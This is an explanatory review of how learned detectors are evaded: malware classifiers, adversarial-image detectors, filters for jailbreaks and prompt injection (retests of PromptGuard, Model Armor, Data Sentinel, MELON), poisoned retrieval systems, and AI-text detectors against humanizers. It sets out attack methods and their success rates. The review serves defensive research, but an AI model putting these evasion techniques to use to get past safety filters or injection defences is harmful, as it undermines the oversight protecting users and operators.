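It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to evade a learned detector. The detector classifies a file using only its feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the file. A researcher with the detector's parameters can calculate which numbers to change, but an attacker needs a real file that produces those numbers and still works. There is generally no way to calculate that file from the numbers.

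Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the first kind of attack a feature-space attack and the second a problem-space attack. A problem-space attack has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- Available transformations. The attacker may, for instance, be able to add code but not safely remove any.
- Preserved semantics. The program must still do what it did before. No general method can prove this, so the attacker has to rely on tests.
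- Plausibility. The result should look like a real program to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The changes must survive routine steps such as deleting code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. If *z* is the original program and *x* its feature vector, the attacker wants to add some change *δ*. A real modification *T* gives

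features of *T*(*z*) = *x* + *δ* + *η*,

where *η* stands for the side-effect features that come along with the change. Code that adds one innocent-looking feature may need a library or a permission that looks suspicious.

Suppose a program scores 4 points above the detector's threshold, and each innocent feature the attacker adds lowers the score by 1. Five features would then bring the program below the threshold. But if the code needed for each feature also raises the score by 0.4, five leave the program 1 point above the threshold, and the attacker needs seven.

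Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems relating feature-space attacks, which change only the feature values given to a detector, to problem-space attacks, which change the program itself. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same constraints. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change in a real program. A detector that withstands every permitted feature change is therefore also safe from real programs, as long as the constraints correctly describe what attackers can do. A detector that fails against some feature changes may still withstand real attacks, because attackers may be unable to make those changes in a real program.

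In their experiment, the difficulty of turning an attack into a working app did not protect the detectors. They used about 170,000 Android apps and attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, together with a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and could only add code. Before the attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps, and the hardened version caught 4,108. The attacker could make every one of these detected apps pass, usually within minutes, except those on which the modification software crashed. The hardened version only forced the attacker to add more features. The modified apps installed and started on a simulated phone, which is a fairly weak test of whether all their functions survived. The attack also applied only to static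 detection, so a detector that monitored the apps as they ran might still have caught them.

### Monotonic classifiers

The monotonic classifier that a spam filter could have used also works against malware if the attacker can only add to a file. A score *f* is monotonic if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*) whenever every feature in *x′* is at least as large as in *x*.

Incer and colleagues built a detector for Windows malware. For each type of yes-or-no feature, they asked whether an attacker could easily switch it on, switch it off, do both or do neither. They dropped the features that were easy to change both ways, and arranged the rest so that the easy change could only make a file look more malicious. For example, importing an extra library is easy, but removing one that the malware uses means finding another way to do what the library did. They also reworked some features. Because attackers can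 easily swap one packer for another, a single feature recorded whether the file used any packer. They kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories.

The monotonic classifier caught an average of 61.9% of malware over five test dates at a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier using every feature. Incer and colleagues call the difference the cost of security. They recovered most of it by flagging a file if either classifier did. One combination caught 73% at the same false positive rate. The monotonic classifier contributed 56 of those percentage points, which an attacker could not reduce by making only the easy changes. A determined attacker could eliminate the 17 points that the ordinary classifier added.

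Microsoft put its first monotonic models into its antivirus in late 2018 and had three by the time of the Cylance disclosure. The monotonic models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both. It said that one monotonic model was blocking malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month that nothing else caught, and that such models were key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance. It published no test in which an informed attacker tried to get past the combined system.

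*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be read as a monotonic one. Roughly, a robust detector has to keep flagging a malicious file after any change the attacker can make. So if files are arranged in the order in which the attacker can turn one into another, the verdict never changes from malicious to innocent along that order.

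*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 pieces of code from innocent apps. Against detectors that were not monotonic, the attacker with full knowledge got an average of 96.4% of previously detected malware through. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and chose pieces at random got 62.3% through. None of the five attackers evaded a monotonic detector. The attacks were simulated using effects on features that earlier researchers had computed, not tested on working modified apps, so the evasion rates may be too high. The result for monotonic detectors is more reliable, by the first of Pierazzi's theorems.

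Herzog and colleagues also tried to reduce this drawback. Most learned detectors add up the evidence from an app's features, as naive Bayes does, so enough benign features can outweigh the malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature separately into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps only the largest number in the app, and it combines these maxima using weights that are never negative. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score. The network that processes individual features can use negative weights, which gives it more freedom to learn.

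They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | F1 without the monotonic constraint | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin, an older neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |

With no attacker, MalSets beat ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison. It lost the least performance, but still performed a fifth worse than the unconstrained version. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a monotonic detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging any innocent app that has all the same features and a few more. This problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it could read every feature string in an app.

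The guarantee also covers only additions. An attacker may find a way to remove or disguise a feature that marks a file as malicious while keeping the function behind it, and Herzog and colleagues describe defending against this as an open problem. Incer and colleagues reasoned about which removals would be difficult but did not measure how long a skilled programmer would need to make them. Monotonicity does not protect the training data from poisoning.

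### How quickly detectors go out of date

A monotonic detector still becomes less accurate over time, because new malware differs from old malware by more than additions. Incer and colleagues trained each of their two classifiers five times, on data up to five successive dates, and tested every version on files scanned just after 3 June 2014. The table shows the share of malware caught, with the false positive rate in brackets.

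| Training data up to | Ordinary classifier | Monotonic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2013 | 46.6% (3.8%) | 44.3% (4.6%) |
| 28 July 2013 | 47.9% (4.0%) | 45.1% (5.5%) |
| 18 November 2013 | 47.3% (1.3%) | 35.8% (2.1%) |
| 3 February 2014 | 44.8% (0.4%) | 32.7% (0.6%) |
| 3 June 2014 | 76.9% (0.9%) | 57.2% (1.1%) |

The ordinary classifier's catch rate fell about as much when it was four months out of date as when it was fourteen months out of date, although the older versions raised many more false alarms. This suggests a sudden change in the malware, or in what people were uploading to VirusTotal, some time in the spring of 2014, rather than a gradual decline.

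The strong EMBER2024 result over twelve weeks is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work after that. Cylance used to advertise that its software stayed effective for much longer. Vice mentions a test commissioned by the company in which its 2015 software recognised malware that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. But a detector may well recognise selected malware families years later while missing a growing share of other malware.

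Detectors age partly because a fixed list of features can't include things that didn't exist when the list was made. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. MalSets converts any string into numbers with a general text model, so it can use a web address or component name that wasn't in its training data. Using every string instead of only those on the fixed list raised its F1 from 35.0 to 38.4.

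Figures like these don't show whether malware changed to escape detection or for other reasons. Pierazzi and colleagues mixed older and newer apps in both their training and test data so they could tell whether the classifier failed because of their attack or because apps had changed over time.

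## Detectors of manipulated inputs and hostile prompts

Fooling an image classifier is easier than disguising malware, because malware has to keep working after it is altered, while a photograph still shows the same thing after every pixel has changed slightly. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to see, so a model may label a picture a frog when people still see a truck.

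Attackers usually find the alteration by calculation. If *x* is the original image, they look for an altered image *x′* that minimises

‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x′*).

The first term measures how much the image has changed. The second, ℓ, is low when the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and *c* sets the balance between the two. Anyone with the model's parameters can use the gradient to compute which way to nudge each pixel to reduce the total, and repeat the step until the model gives the wrong label.

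By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers label manipulated images correctly, and most had failed. Several groups turned to detection, which looked easier because a detector would only have to identify and reject a manipulated image, without labeling it correctly.

### Ten detectors retested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten of these detectors. They used two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object. They first attacked the classifier as if no detector existed. Then they gave the attacker the detector's parameters and put its score into the attacker's objective, which in the simplest case became

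‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · (ℓ(*x′*) + ℓ_D(*x′*)),

where ℓ_D falls to zero once the detector accepts the image. The search for a wrong label then also became a search for an image that the detector would pass.

In the table, distortion is the average distance between the altered image and the original, compared with the distance an attacker needs when there is no detector.

| What the detector measured | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
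|---|---|---|
| Signs of alteration in the image, learned by a second network (two detectors) | Caught at least 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% at a 40% false positive rate | Always evaded, with about 10% more distortion on MNIST |
| Signs of alteration in the classifier's inner layers, learned by a second network | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 at a 28% false positive rate | Evaded, with 34% more distortion |
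| Unusual use of the minor patterns of variation among pixels | Worked on MNIST, found no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| Nothing directly; the classifier saw only the main patterns of variation | No separate test | Easier to fool than a standard unprotected network |
| Patterns of variation in the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST at a 37% false positive rate | Already ineffective |
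| Statistical differences between a whole batch of images and normal ones | Missed a batch of 100 altered images | Already ineffective |
| How typical the last hidden layer's values were for the predicted class | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, with 86% more distortion |
| Whether predictions stayed stable when parts of the network switched off at random | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
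| Nothing directly; the system blurred the image before classifying it | Stopped 80% of the weaker attack images | Evaded with no extra distortion |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. The designers had mostly tested against older, weaker attacks. For example, the network that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images from two simple attacks, but against a stronger one it caught 81% and raised false alarms on more than a quarter of normal images.

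The detector that looked at minor patterns among pixels relied on a real but accidental difference between normal and adversarial MNIST images. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST digit are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks of the time left faint values there. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the edges unchanged, and CIFAR-10 pictures have no such blank border. Other detectors probably also relied on quirks of particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known property that all adversarial examples share and normal images lack.

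Random switching was the only defence they considered "not completely broken". The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first informed attack. They worked out why the search was getting stuck, wrote a different objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector worked fairly well. Even the fivefold distortion on CIFAR-10 was too small for a person to see.

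Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. In one test, the attacker trained a surrogate on half the data while the defender trained on the other half. Images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the defended model 98% of the time, and they needed only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack on an undefended model.

### The retests of 2018 and 2020

Designers of later defences often attacked their own systems, but the attacks were frequently too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* retested nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had mostly made the gradient useless, so the usual search for adversarial examples failed, but the examples still existed and a better search could find them.

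Only one of the nine was a detector, and its designers said they had not intended it as a defence. It measured how an image's internal representation was spaced relative to its nearest neighbours. They had included this score in an attacker's objective and reported that the attack never succeeded. That result should have been a warning, because they had set no limit on distortion, and an attacker who can change an image without limit should eventually beat any classifier. In the retest, the detector accepted as normal 97% of attack images made without regard for it, compared with 98% of untouched images.

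By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and found attacks that reduced the performance of each below what had been claimed. The detectors among them failed to varying degrees.

One detector added random noise to an image and measured how much the classifier's scores changed, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than normal images. The reported detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that existing attacks produced images with unusually high or low classifier confidence, and that the detector was picking this up. When they aimed for images with ordinary scores instead, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false positive rate on normal images.

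Another detector, meant to protect a speech recogniser, transcribed the opening of a recording separately and compared the result with the opening of the full transcript. In the retest, the attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median distortion rose from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536, so the detector made the attack slightly harder at best.

A third system, which held up better, used a separate detector for each class of image. Its designers trained the detectors on adversarial examples generated afresh throughout training, a method known as adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that the system would resist their attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack reduced the share of images it handled correctly from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Even 37% was less than an ordinary classifier achieved with full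 adversarial training and no detector.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They said someone has to study each defence and tailor an attack to it, which makes a convincing test laborious.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gave a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is easier than classification. It treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. The detector is robust at an image *x* up to distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance *ε* of *x*.

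Anyone who has such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to *ε*/2. Given an image *x̂*, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector gives *x̂* a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, search all the images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for an image *x′* that the detector accepts, and use the label of *x′*.

Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2 to reach *x̂*. The search in step 2 always finds something, because *x* itself lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Whatever *x′* the search finds also has the right label, because

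*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*,

and within *ε* of *x* the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to *ε*/2 yields a detector robust up to *ε*, though this detector may reject more normal images.

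The result gives a quick check on published claims. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 detector that handles 90% of images correctly when the attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 steps implies a classifier that gets 90% right when the limit is 4 steps. The best classifier at the time got about 79% right. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any that existed. For one detector, the claimed figure was 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier. None of the papers mentioned that its method would be a breakthrough in classification. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

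This doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false, or that good detection is impossible. The search in step 2 would take far too long with a neural network, so nobody could use the classifier in practice. A practical detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier does. Tramèr thought this unlikely, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. But he acknowledged that the question was open.

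A claim can also pass the check and still be wrong. The noise-based detector that fell from 71.4% to 0% was one of the two whose claims looked plausible. Tramèr calculated that its claim implied a classifier with about 66% accuracy, below the 79% that researchers had already reached.

Results for systems with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. The best guaranteed classifier got 39% of CIFAR-10 images right when each pixel could change by up to 4 steps, and the best guaranteed detector handled 37% correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8.

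The proof requires a distance measure under which going directly from *x* to *x′* is never longer than going through *x̂*. The usual measure for stickers or patches placed on part of an image lacks this property. The proof also has little relevance to text prompts, since their writers can usually start from scratch and needn't stay close to any innocent original.

### A detector trained against its own attackers

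*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) repeated the informed attack on four older types of detector score, based on the classifier's confidence, its raw outputs or its inner layers. At false positive rates of about 5%, the detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the attack images. In eleven of the twelve tests the AUROC was below 0.2, much worse than guessing, because the attack had pushed the scores so far that altered images usually scored as less suspicious than real ones.

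Their own detector, the verifier, is a second classifier that rejects an image if it gives little support to the first classifier's label. During training, they kept generating images that fooled the first classifier and challenged the current verifier. When the attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount, the verifier accepted 51% to 57% of attack images. In one comparison, removing the training against attacks raised the share of attack images accepted from 54% to almost 100%.

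But the benefit depended on the type of change. When the attacker instead had a limit on the total change to the image, the verifier accepted about 95% of attack images on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed both the verifier and the attacks on it, and the earlier retests suggest that an outside team might find a stronger attack.

Adversarial training has had similar limits elsewhere. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it is robust in tests, but that it is hard to scale to larger models, protects poorly against kinds of attack not used in training, and reduces accuracy on normal images. The paper also found no defence that combined practical robustness with scalability and provable guarantees.

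### Filters for hostile prompts

Language models introduced new kinds of attacks to detect. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or email, and can make an AI agent act against its user. Developers often respond by adding a filter to flag hostile text in the model's input or harmful content in its replies.

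Four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested in 2025 were filters of this kind. The attacker had plenty of computing power and, depending on the defence, could see the full parameters, the system's scores or only its final output. The team used several kinds of automated search and ran an online competition with over 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

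Six of the defences reworded the model's instructions or retrained the model to resist attacks, rather than detecting them. The automated attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against each. One retrained model let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed test but 96% of the adaptive ones.

The automated attacker could see the score and verdict of each of the four filters. It got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many real messages. The filters already had higher false positive rates than the other defences.

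The 71% is probably not the most that a determined attacker could achieve against PIGuard. In a selection of scenarios that both the automated search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the participants between them succeeded in all. (That comparison favours the humans somewhat, since it counts a scenario as beaten if any one of several hundred people managed it.)

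Two more detectors relied on information that the attacker was not supposed to have. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret key to repeat and tells it to ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. The attack got past this check in every case.

MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a hidden, harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions for those actions probably came from the material it read and not from the user. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the design and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but a defender could not count on it under Kerckhoffs's principle, because the method was public.

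Nasr and colleagues tested each of the twelve defences using its original paper's set-up and the attack they expected to work best, so the success rates are not a ranking of the defences. They still considered filters worth using, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. An agent that could do serious damage also needs limits on what it may do, because these can help even when a filter misses the attack.

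### Several filters in a row

Using several detectors forces an attacker to beat all of them at once, but this helps only if they fail for different reasons. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence for systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection so that the system repeats the falsehood. The first layer screened new documents, the second ranked retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seemed, and the third compared answers from three different language models.

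In a static test on a collection of 2.68 million passages, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. The team then tried an attacker who knew how the first layer worked. That layer missed all 500 of the new false documents, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% of the time without it. On a second collection, the success rate was 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

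The later layers couldn't make up for the first because they relied on the same retrieved documents. When most of those documents were false, all three language models tended to repeat the same false answer. An operator who treated agreement as a sign of truth would therefore have trusted the system most when it was most often wrong. In one test, the models' agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while nearly 99% of attacks succeeded.

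The defence did have some benefit, because the changes that evaded its first layer seem to have made the documents less effective. Against the undefended system, the original documents succeeded 79% of the time and the disguised ones 56%.

### How much work an attack takes

Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker with ample resources could break each defence, and deliberately did not consider how much effort it would take. Effort also matters to a company defending a public service, because most users won't spend a day trying to get a forbidden answer.

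Better safeguards have made some attacks slower. According to the UK government's December 2025 press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, and protection varied between companies. The figure covers all safeguards together, so it does not show how much of the delay came from detectors and how much from training models to refuse.

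The 40-fold increase applies to the time it takes to find a working attack. Using one that somebody else has found can take minutes. A universal jailbreak is especially valuable because its finder can reuse it for many questions or share it with people who could never have found it themselves. The protection that the extra hours provide therefore depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

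## Detectors of AI-written text

People who pass off machine-written text as their own usually have to keep only its meaning, and the same point can be worded in many ways. This gives them more freedom than a spammer, who has to keep the sales pitch, or a malware author, who has to keep the program working. The adversary may be a student, a seller of fake reviews or a marketer with hundreds of machine-written blog posts, and any of them can have another AI model do the rewording.

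The detector can examine only the finished text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions and can follow up on an odd answer.

### Predictability and learned differences

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Perplexity averages these probabilities over a text of *n* words:

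perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | the words before *wᵢ*)).

A text's perplexity is 5 if the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 5, and 40 if it gives every word a probability of 1 in 40. Language models mostly generate words to which they assign high probability, so machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, and the detector flags text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

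Text on some subjects is predictable no matter who writes it, so later versions add a comparison. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks whether they lower its probability, which they usually do if a model wrote it. Binoculars divides the passage's perplexity by a baseline computed from two language models' predictions on the same passage. Neither method needs to be trained on examples of machine text.

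A trained classifier needs examples of human and machine text, from which it learns whatever separates the two. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). *AI Correction* (2023) reports that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and flagged 9% of human ones. If it had checked equal numbers of each, about a quarter of its flags would have been wrong.

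Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, partly through better training examples. If the human texts were mostly restaurant reviews and the machine texts mostly essays, a classifier could do well by learning to recognise restaurant reviews. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe in *DAMAGE* how their employer, the detector company Pangram Labs, avoids this. A language model writes a "synthetic mirror" of each human document, on the same topic and of about the same length. After a first round of training, the team runs the classifier over a large collection of human text, gathers the false positives, and trains again with these and their mirrors included.

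### The limit set by overlap

No classifier can separate texts that people and machines are equally likely to write. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this to bound the AUROC of any detector.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines the total variation distance (TV) between a human and a machine source of text as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. If 70% of machine essays and 20% of human essays fall into a certain set, and no other set gives a bigger difference, then TV is 0.5. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

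A detector with a fixed threshold simply picks out a set of texts to flag. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under the machine source, and its false positive rate is the probability under the human source, so the two can differ by at most TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. Plotting this ceiling for every false positive rate from 0 to 1 and taking the area underneath gives the bound:

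AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV = 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a strict threshold, where a university accepts false accusations against only 1% of innocent students, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine essays when TV is 0.5 and 21% when it is 0.2. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't give the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV shrinks as language models improve. Their evidence came from small artificial languages and four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they had to collapse the model's whole vocabulary into five groups of words.

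Later results fit the assumption poorly, at least for unedited chatbot text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on passages by four leading models of that year, and Pangram's AUROC was about 0.998 or higher in every genre. By the bound, an AUROC that high requires a TV of at least about 0.94. One explanation is that after developers teach a chatbot to imitate human text, they train it further to be a helpful assistant, which probably leaves a recognisable style. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which commercial detectors mostly failed on text from "base" models, which have not had the further training.

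The total variation distance between machine text and human text depends on what people do with a model as well as on how capable it is. Rewriting machine text can reduce the distance, and a developer can increase it by adding a watermark.

### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can still work when the TV is small if it is given more text. A single toss hardly distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, but several hundred tosses do. Similarly, if *n* independent texts all come from the same source, the TV between collections of *n* human texts and *n* AI texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

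If TV for a single text is *δ*, the number of texts needed for the best detector to reach an AUROC of *ε* grows in proportion to

(1/*δ*²) · log(1/(1 − *ε*)).

Halving *δ* therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. The sentences of one essay depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts. A second theorem adds terms to account for this dependence.

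In experiments with models of the time, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, though longer passages still helped. They also estimated that the best possible detector would improve from 0.58 to 0.97 if it compared strings of six words instead of single words. That estimate is probably too high, because they had only 500 passages of each kind and most six-word strings would occur in only one passage, which makes any two collections look different.

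The two results don't conflict, as Schnell also points out, because the bound applies to whatever text the detector sees. For a teacher with one short essay, the bound depends on the TV between human and machine essays of that length. If that is small, the text alone isn't enough to tell reliably who wrote it. An investigator with 500 posts from one social media account can use the TV between collections of 500 posts, which may be close to 1 even if the TV between single posts is small. But this assumes that all the posts have the same origin, which is false for an account that mixes human and machine posts. An adversary can also rewrite every post, which reduces the differences that the investigator hopes to combine.

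Both theorems also treat human writing as one source. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language do not produce samples from the same distribution. A general-purpose detector has to work even for the person whose style is closest to a machine's. If it models that person's writing incorrectly, more text will only increase its confidence in the wrong verdict.

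### What humanizers do to detection rates

Humanizers are services that rewrite machine text to evade detectors. Masrour and colleagues read samples from 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted them into three tiers by writing quality. Some tools were language models instructed to write more like a person, and others mainly swapped in synonyms. The worst added invented citations or rows of question marks. Even the best tier usually made the text less fluent. GPT-4o judged the rewrite more fluent than the original 26% of the time for that tier and under 3% for the worst.

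Estimates of how well humanizers work vary widely. Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, in six genres from news to restaurant reviews. They had four language models each write matching passages, then ran those through a humanizer called StealthGPT. They tested three commercial detectors and an old open-source one. They declared no conflicts of interest, and part of their funding came from a Google research programme.

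Masrour and colleagues used student essays and tested detection only on the best tier of tools. They had an obvious interest in the outcome because they were comparing their own company's methods with competitors' methods.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used the abstracts of 642 published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a fresh abstract from the article. A humanizer called Undetectable AI then rewrote everything. Pangram gave the University of Notre Dame team access to its detector, but the results were unfavourable to the company.

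| Study | Detector | Machine text caught | Caught after humanizing | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | GPTZero | 96% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Masrour and colleagues | Their classifier before retraining | 100% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Masrour and colleagues | The same classifier retrained on humanized text | 100% | 97% | 3.4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 93–100% | 23–74% | 0–2.4% |
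| Jabarian and Imas | OriginalityAI | 96–100% | 79–98% | 0–2.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 98–100% | 95–100% | 0–0.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 56% | 4% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 81% | 1.5% | 0% |

The ranges cover different genres and language models. The figures from Karr and colleagues are for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people must have written without a chatbot's help. The other results for the open-source detector in the Chicago study mean little because it flagged between 31% and 78% of human-written passages, depending on genre.

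Detectors in the Notre Dame study had low catch rates before the text was humanized, mostly because the study counted rewrites that stayed fairly close to the human original as machine text. But Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles, and GPTZero missed about 15%.

The gap after humanizing is harder to explain, though Pangram's training may partly account for it. Pangram caught at least 95% of humanized passages in the Chicago study, which used StealthGPT, and almost none in the Notre Dame study, which used Undetectable AI. Masrour and colleagues put StealthGPT in their best tier of humanizers and Undetectable AI in their worst, and they trained their final classifier only on output from the best tier. If Pangram's commercial detector was trained similarly, it had seen StealthGPT's output but not Undetectable AI's. However, none of the papers establishes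 what the commercial detector was trained on, and Masrour and colleagues say that their own classifier also works on humanizers that were not in its training data.

The thresholds differed too. Jabarian and Imas fitted a separate threshold for each detector and genre, using the same passages on which they measured the errors. For Pangram, whose scores run from 0 to 1, these thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Karr and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. The humanized abstracts from 2023 to 2025 scored about 0.03 on average, so a threshold of 0.002 might have caught some of them. But the thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram also caught every humanized novel excerpt at a threshold of 1, the strictest possible.

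A humanizer's success also seems to depend on the settings and the text. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 in which 11 humanizers rewrote 33 machine-written texts and seven commercial detectors scored the results. The average probability the detectors gave that a text was human ranged from 0.13 for Undetectable AI, the least successful humanizer, to 0.96 for the most successful. Yet Undetectable AI had beaten two detectors almost every time in the Notre Dame study. A detector's result against one humanizer is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against another, or even against the same one on other texts.

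A rewrite that passes the detector may still be useless if it gets the facts wrong. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, but Wang and colleagues looked for numbers, names and quoted phrases that had changed or disappeared. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the documents containing such details had at least one altered. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but the range for numbers and names alone was still 11% to 58%. There were only about 20 documents per tool. The tools that evaded detection best did not clearly make more of these changes. A student can correct them while reading through one essay, but a company that humanizes hundreds of articles may not bother to check each one.

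### Retraining on humanized text

Masrour and colleagues retrained their classifier with humanized text that made up less than 1% of the training data, and repeated that text many times to give it more weight. They also humanized human documents and kept them labeled "human", so the classifier had to learn to ignore the effects of humanizing instead of treating them as a sign of machine text.

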